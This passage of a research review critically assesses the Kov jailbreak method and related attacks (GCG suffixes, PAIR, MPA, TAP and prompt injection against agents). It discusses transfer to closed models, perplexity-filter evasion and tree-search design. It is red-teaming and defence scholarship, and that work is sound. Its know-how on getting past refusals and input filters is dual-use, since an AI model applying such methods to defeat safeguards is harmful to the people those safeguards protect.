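Moss emphasizes that Kov jailbroke GPT-3.5 with only ten queries. This number counts only queries to the target during the search, not the replies Moss collected afterwards for the evaluation or the computation on the surrogate, for which the paper gives no total. That computation can be roughly estimated from the example in the code's documentation, which tests 64 candidate swaps at each NGCG step. If each of ten suffixes took 100 steps, the number shown in Moss's training plots, a single request would require 64,000 evaluations of Vicuna.

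GCG sends no queries to the target while it optimizes a suffix, and it still succeeded on four of the five requests. Kov's ten queries therefore added one success, and even that may not be due to the tree search. A much simpler method would generate ten GCG suffixes, send each to GPT-3.5 once and keep the one with the highest score. Zou and colleagues had already found that trying several suffixes raised the success rate considerably. Moss did not compare Kov with this simpler method, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of having ten tries.

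Moss ran all the methods for a comparable number of iterations to make the comparison fair. But one iteration of Kov's outer search can contain an entire inner search, so the methods may still have used different amounts of computation.

Moss did not test PAIR, which would have been a natural comparison because it also learns from the target's replies. Chao and colleagues reported that PAIR needed an average of 33.0 queries per success on GPT-3.5, about three times Kov's full budget of ten, but the two figures are hard to compare because they come from different requests, model versions and tests of success. PAIR also stops as soon as it succeeds, so it might have finished after one or two queries on the three requests that GPT-3.5 answered without any attack.

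### How natural the suffixes are

Moss's evidence for naturalness is that the average log-perplexity of the five suffixes was 12.9 for Kov and 14.3 for GCG. Perplexity itself, as *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) defines it, is the exponential of this number. If Moss used natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are

$$e^{14.3} \approx 1{,}600{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad e^{12.9} \approx 400{,}000$$

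Kov's suffixes thus have about a quarter of the perplexity of GCG's, but it is still extremely high. A model that gave each of the roughly 32,000 tokens in Vicuna's vocabulary the same probability would have a log-perplexity of 10.4 on any text. Both sets of suffixes have a higher log-perplexity than that, so they consist largely of tokens that Vicuna gives very low probabilities.

Ordinary text has far lower perplexity than these values. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for a plain four-word sentence and 1,045 for the same sentence with one letter doubled. Hardy and colleagues report an average log-perplexity of 3.67 for ASTPrompter's attacks and 4.28 for a set of hostile prompts written by people, equivalent to perplexities of about 39 and 72. These measurements all come from different models, and ASTPrompter had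 the easier task of attacking models without safety training, but such differences can hardly explain a gap of several thousandfold.

Moss notes that one Kov suffix contains the word the agreeing reply should start with, so a reader can guess how the suffix works. GCG's suffixes also sometimes contained recognizable fragments, so this is not clearly an advance.

Moss did not test whether a perplexity filter would catch the suffixes, which is what matters in practice. Jain and colleagues set a filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix. On each of five open models, at most 1% of prompts with GCG suffixes got through. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studied instructions hidden in material that a model reads for its user. It similarly found that a perplexity threshold worked very well against an attack that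 produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that produced readable text.

Kov's short suffixes may help it pass a perplexity filter more than its naturalness penalty does. Suppose that a 12-token request has a log-perplexity of 4. Adding a GCG suffix of the standard 20 tokens, at 14.3, brings the average over the whole prompt to about 10.4. Shortening that suffix to eight tokens lowers the average by 2.3, to 8.1. Replacing it with an eight-token Kov suffix, at 12.9, lowers the average by only another 0.5, to 7.6. A filter that checks ten tokens at a time removes most of the advantage of a short suffix, because the whole suffix fits inside one window, where the average is about 11.

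Perplexity filters also flag harmless prompts, which limits their use, so some unnatural attacks may still get through. The filter that Jain and colleagues tested flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked ten tokens at a time. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, according to the Gemini study. Jain and colleagues considered it unacceptable to block so many harmless prompts and suggested passing suspicious ones to further checks instead.

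### Why the suffixes failed on GPT-4

Moss's result on GPT-4 is weak evidence on its own, because five failures in five attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 52%. A larger test by Chao and colleagues makes the result more credible. They optimized GCG suffixes on Vicuna for 100 requests and tried the successful ones on other models. The suffixes worked 57% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4.

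Moss attributes the drop mainly to OpenAI's continued updates to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues had jailbroken the March 2023 version, while Moss tested a November 2023 version. Souly and colleagues similarly found that GCG suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 but not on two newer models, and suggested that developers may have trained those models against such suffixes. This explanation is plausible, but the attack had also changed. Zou and colleagues had optimized longer suffixes on many requests and more than one model. The suffixes in Moss's test, including those from the GCG baseline, had only eight tokens and came from one request and one surrogate model. The weaker attack may explain some of the drop.

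Moss also suggests that content moderation may be built into GPT-4, but the OpenAI post cited for this is about using GPT-4 to moderate other content, not its own replies. OpenAI did filter replies in the ChatGPT web interface, where Moss could not reproduce many of the GPT-3.5 jailbreaks, but the main results came through the developer interface. Chao and colleagues also used the developer interface, and PAIR succeeded there on 48% of requests with a version of GPT-4 newer than Moss's. A filter that blocked harmful replies should have stopped PAIR too. A filter on strange-looking inputs would fit both results, although there is no direct evidence that OpenAI used one.

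Vicuna may also have been a poor surrogate for GPT-4, since its training on ChatGPT conversations would mainly have helped suffixes transfer to GPT-3.5. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested on open models whether jailbreaks transfer better between more similar models. They trained a surrogate on a target's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, and added some of the surrogate's own refusals so that it would not lose its safety training. To measure similarity, they found the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's internal activations, and calculated how much the two sets overlapped. Training made the models more similar by this measure, and jailbreaks then transferred better from the surrogate to the target, even though the surrogate had never trained on the target's replies to harmful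 requests.

This supports the explanation for Vicuna's success on GPT-3.5, but it explains the failure on GPT-4 less well. Angell and colleagues also found that strong jailbreaks transferred well between some pairs of dissimilar models. When Chao and colleagues sent GPT-4 PAIR prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 27% succeeded. Attacks developed on Vicuna could therefore work on GPT-4 if they were in ordinary language. Most likely, GPT-4 had become resistant to nonsense suffixes in particular, whether or not OpenAI deliberately trained it against them.

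The experiment doesn't show how well Kov would perform if it searched against GPT-4 directly, because Moss only tested GPT-4 with suffixes that Kov had selected for GPT-3.5. Feedback from GPT-4 might have led to better suffixes, but the results give little reason to expect this, since GPT-4's replies had an average moderation score of 0.002 whatever the prompt. That score has no equivalent of the miss distance in adaptive stress testing, so if every reply is a refusal with nearly the same score, Kov's ten queries provide almost no information to guide its search.

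## Do transferred suffixes and tree search work on newer models?

Kov assumes that suffixes optimized on an open model will work on a closed one, and that a search that looks ahead will find better attacks than a greedy search. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested versions of both ideas on newer models, apparently without building on Kov. GCG suffixes usually transferred poorly to newer closed models. Tree search did better, but mainly in attacks that rewrite the whole prompt.

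### Transfer to newer closed models

*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with requests from HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark. On GPT-4.1, 16.3% of the requests succeeded without any attack, 31.3% with transferred GCG suffixes and 41.0% with PAIR. On GPT-5, all three rates were zero. The percentages imply a test set of 300 requests, and zero successes in 300 attempts would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 1.2%.

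Kov's failure on GPT-4 seemed specific to nonsense suffixes, because PAIR still worked on that model. GPT-5 resisted both kinds of attack, but Lian and colleagues' own method sometimes worked. It builds a readable prompt a few tokens at a time, keeping only continuations that are likely under a surrogate model. It accepts any reply that agrees to the request, whereas GCG aims for one fixed opening to the reply. With Vicuna as the surrogate, the method succeeded on 18.7% of requests to GPT-5, so an old surrogate can still produce attacks that transfer. The result also supports Moss's aim of making attacks read naturally, though Kov fell far short of it. On open models, the new method's prompts had average perplexities of about 20 to 40, compared with roughly 400,000 for Kov's suffixes.

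Lian and colleagues accessed GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, and its content filter may partly explain the zeros on that model. They write that GPT-5 had often begun a harmful reply when the filter blocked it. However, the error message they print gives the prompt as the reason for the block, so the filter may have acted before GPT-5 wrote anything. Either way, the rates measure GPT-5 and the filter together.

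Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) studied a different threat, prompt injection, in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. In this kind of attack, the attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. They used GCG to optimize tokens on both sides of the hidden instruction, with the small open model Qwen3-4B as the surrogate. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's task, for example by sending an unauthorized message.

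On Qwen3-4B, injections optimized for one task worked 61.3% of the time, and those optimized for many tasks worked 47.5%. The rates were between about 22% and 36% on three larger Qwen models, at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks transfer better between similar models. TAP, a prompt-level attack that uses the target's replies, succeeded about 5% of the time on GPT-5, but over four independent attempts its many-task version succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs.

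A better optimizer does not necessarily make suffixes transfer to newer models. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed GCG's loss to also penalize replies that agree at first and then refuse, and replies that agree but contain nothing harmful. A suffix optimized on Vicuna-7B succeeded on 82% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, against 30% for ordinary GCG, but on only 8% with GPT-4 Turbo, 6% with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% with Gemini 2 Flash. Almost all the improvement was on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose conversations had helped train Vicuna.

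Some studies report much better transfer. *SlotGCG* (2026) describes a version of GCG that inserts tokens at several positions in the prompt. The study also used Vicuna-7B as the surrogate, and tested the tokens on the 388 requests that Zou and colleagues had used. For targets including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reports success rates comparable to or above those in the original GCG paper. This is hard to reconcile with the 4% success rate that Xu and colleagues found on Gemini 2 Flash. The positions of the tokens may contribute to the difference, but so may the judging, because the SlotGCG test relied on a GPT model while Xu and colleagues had people confirm each success.

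*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary GCG suffixes from Llama 2 worked on 44.8% of requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite (the paper gives both names). However, the test prompts also told the target how to begin its reply. That instruction pushes towards the same agreeing opening as the suffix, so the suffix may not account for the whole 44.8%.

### Why the success rates cannot be pooled

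An average of these rates would mean little. Making an agent perform a particular action is probably harder than getting a harmful reply. Hofer and colleagues, however, made transfer easier by testing only injections that had already worked on the surrogate. Xu and colleagues tested their suffix on a set that included the 25 requests they had used to optimize it, which may have raised its success rate. The Azure filter probably lowered the rates on GPT-5. Requests, surrogates and judges also differed, so comparisons are safest within a single study.

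The choice of surrogate can greatly affect whether suffixes transfer. *SALSA* (2026) presents a model that learns to generate suffixes from examples optimized on open models. In the paper's tests on GPT-4o, an earlier generator's success depended strongly on which models had been used to optimize its examples. A failed transfer from one surrogate therefore does not show that a target is immune to suffixes.

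Few tests cover later models, and most of them use other attacks. *JailBound* (2026) reports that prompts optimized on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. *SEAL* (2026), which studies attacks through an agent's tools, reports that triggers optimized on open surrogates still worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. There appears to be no published test of ordinary GCG suffixes on the leading models of late 2026.

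### Whether surrogate loss is a good guide

Kov's inner search, NGCG-TS, prefers suffixes with a low loss on the surrogate. Zou and colleagues had already seen transfer decline late in a GCG run while the loss kept falling. *AnchorRep* (2026), a defence paper, found a similar pattern when it reused GCG suffixes on requests they were not optimized for. Suffixes with a loss of at least 1.5 worked on 71.3% of these requests, compared with 46.3% for low-loss suffixes. The best suffix worked on 93.1%, although its loss of 2.04 would normally count as a failed optimization.

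The comparison used only 15 suffixes and measured transfer between requests, not between models. *JailBound* provides some evidence on transfer between models. On GPT-5.1, its more aggressively optimized prompts succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 40.3% for prompts from a second branch of its search. A more thorough search on the surrogate could therefore make Kov's suffixes less effective on the target. Kov's outer search can discard such suffixes based on the target's replies, but with ten queries it cannot discard many.

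Hofer and colleagues also questioned the value of gradients. In part of their benchmark, they replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlists with random tokens and kept everything else the same. On Qwen3-4B, random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for gradient-based ones. If this holds for jailbreaks too, Kov might work just as well with a simpler inner search.

### Tree search over whole prompts

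Moss suggested applying Kov's approach to prompt-level attacks. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Based Prompt Autogeneration for Jailbreak Attacks against LLMs* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a method, MPA, without citing Kov. Each action in MPA's tree is one of ten general rewriting strategies, such as setting up a role-play or changing the tense. An attacker model applies the chosen strategy, the target replies, and an evaluator model scores the reply from 1 to 10. The search stops at the first success or after 100 attempts.

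To choose a strategy, MPA uses a relative of Kov's UCT rule known as PUCT, which picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The new term is $P(s,a)$, a prior estimate of how promising an action is. MPA computes it as one minus the probability that the target's reply starts with a typical refusal word, such as "I'm". If two strategies have been visited equally often, a prior of 0.9 gives nine times the exploration bonus of a prior of 0.1. Computing the prior requires access to the target's token probabilities, which Kov doesn't need.

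On 50 AdvBench requests, MPA succeeded on 98% with GPT-4o-mini and PAIR on 96%, and both needed about 20 attempts on average. On the open model Llama-3-8B, MPA succeeded on 100% and PAIR on 74%. But without the prior, MPA's success rate fell to 70% on GPT-4o-mini and 58% on Llama-3-8B, both below PAIR's. MPA's tree search therefore beat PAIR only when the prior gave it a good early signal of which branches would avoid a refusal. Kov's estimate from the surrogate's reply may not be a good enough signal.

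In *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2027, first posted in November 2025), Li and Song use a similar search to train a model to resist attacks. Their search combines eight categories of rewriting strategies in sequences of up to eight steps, and generates several outputs at each step to reduce the effect of a single lucky reply. They then train both the attacker and the defending model on the results, giving more weight to attacks that the search found rarely or only after several steps. After each round, the search starts again against the updated defender.

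Across four small open models and three attacks (GCG, PAIR and TAP), the average attack success rate was 65.1% without a defence, 11.9% with the best existing defence and 8.8% with the newly trained defenders. The defenders refused harmless requests about two percentage points more often than the original models. This defensive use of tree search is more convincing than Moss's "aligned" suffixes, because Li and Song tested the models against actual attacks and checked for excessive refusals. But they did not test large commercial models. Their success rate also averages a language model's verdict with a check for refusal phrases, so it does not measure harmful help alone.

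An ablation, which removes one part of a method to see its effect, supports using the search. Replacing the search with random rewriting weakened the defender about seven times as much as replacing the search's prior with a uniform one. This seems to conflict with MPA's dependence on its prior, but the two studies measured different things. A search that misses many jailbreaks may still find enough varied examples to train a defender.

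Li and Song also reran MPA on Llama-3-8B. They got a 71.3% success rate on a set of 100 requests for which Wu and colleagues had reported 97%. Li and Song allowed half as many attempts and used a different measure of success, which may explain the gap.

### Which parts of the decision process matter

Modeling jailbreaks as a Markov decision process leaves many choices open, including the reward, the set of actions and the number of steps. Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) varied these one at a time in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, over many trials, to choose which of five rewriting instructions to give to a helper model. Kov instead plans separately for each request.

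They compared a dense reward, which gives partial credit for a reply's similarity to a reference answer, with a sparse reward, which is 1 if the similarity exceeds 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The table shows the resulting attack success rates:

| Target model | No attack | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
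| Tiny Aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

Mohammedalamen and colleagues conclude that dense rewards and longer episodes matter most, but their results are more mixed. The dense reward did slightly better on the two Llama models, with overlapping confidence intervals, and the sparse reward did better on the other two by a larger and clearer margin. Longer episodes helped on Llama, but the shortest episodes (five steps) worked best on Qwen, and length made almost no difference on Tiny Aya.

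The dense reward did perform better in every test that placed safety classifiers around the target. Partial credit is probably most useful when full success is rare. Kov's moderation score is already dense in form, but it would help little against a model like GPT-4, whose replies scored almost the same regardless of the prompt.

Doubling the number of rewriting instructions from five to ten lowered the success rate. Kov has far more possible actions, so progressive widening, its limit on new suffixes, is probably essential. Two standard learning algorithms performed about equally well. All these results depend on similarity to reference answers from an unaligned version of Vicuna, some of which may be refusals.

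### Lookahead and breadth

In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao and colleagues use "depth" to mean a long GCG run that follows a single suffix. Moss criticized the same thing, so the title doesn't contradict Moss's case for looking several swaps ahead. Their alternative starts ten runs of 30 steps each, selects four of the resulting suffixes and continues each for 50 steps, for a total of 500 steps, the same as one standard GCG run.

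Xiao and colleagues optimized the suffixes on Llama 2, where the success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. It rose from 43.3% to 80.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 44.8% to 56.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. More starts did not always help, because each one left fewer steps for developing the best suffixes. They also report that the search took less than half as long. The number of steps was the same, so the speedup must have another cause, perhaps running the short searches in parallel.

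Besides searching more broadly, the new method changes how suffixes are selected, by counting how many training requests have a low loss and giving extra weight to the hardest half. The success rate on Llama 2 was 55.0% when Xiao and colleagues used these criteria only to choose which suffixes to continue, and 65.2% when they used them only for the final choice. The main comparison has no version that combines several starts with the ordinary loss throughout, so we can't tell from it how much breadth contributes by itself.

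These results support keeping several branches, as Kov does, but not necessarily its use of lookahead. Xiao and colleagues use a much simpler method than NGCG-TS, picking branches by their current losses without first exploring what each could lead to. Neither Moss nor Xiao and colleagues ran a fair test of lookahead, which would give both methods the same number of model evaluations.

### Learned estimates of a branch's value

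Lookahead takes less computation if the search can predict how a branch will turn out. Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, trained such a predictor for automated safety audits, in which one model holds a conversation with another to find problems such as deception or flattery. They treat the audit as a Markov decision process whose state is the conversation so far and whose reward $r(s)$ is a judge model's score for the unwanted behaviour. In one version, they compute the value of each state in past audits from the best continuation that the auditor explored:

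$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_{s'} V(s')$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. If two harmless turns lead to a final reply that scores 0.8, the first turn has a value of $0.9^2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.65$, although its own score is zero. A value probe is a linear function that predicts this value from the target model's internal activations.

A value probe learns from what actually happened later in earlier searches, whereas Kov relies on the surrogate's loss and its immediate reply.

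Jao and Lampinen used their probes to guide a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of branches at each step and drops the rest. They tested it on three Gemma 3 models and 18 unwanted behaviours. The highest judge score in each audit was about 50% higher on average than in standard audits that used the same number of tokens. Beam search also beat the standard audits when it kept branches at random, so part of the gain came from exploring several branches. Moss's experiment had no comparable control that chose branches at random.

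Value probes need the target's activations, so outsiders could not use them directly on GPT-4 or GPT-5, though a company testing its own model could. Jao and Lampinen showed that a probe can be trained on audits of a smaller model, but it still needs the activations of the model under test. For a closed target, Kov could try to predict the target's future scores from the surrogate's activations instead, but this would work only if the two models responded similarly to suffixes.
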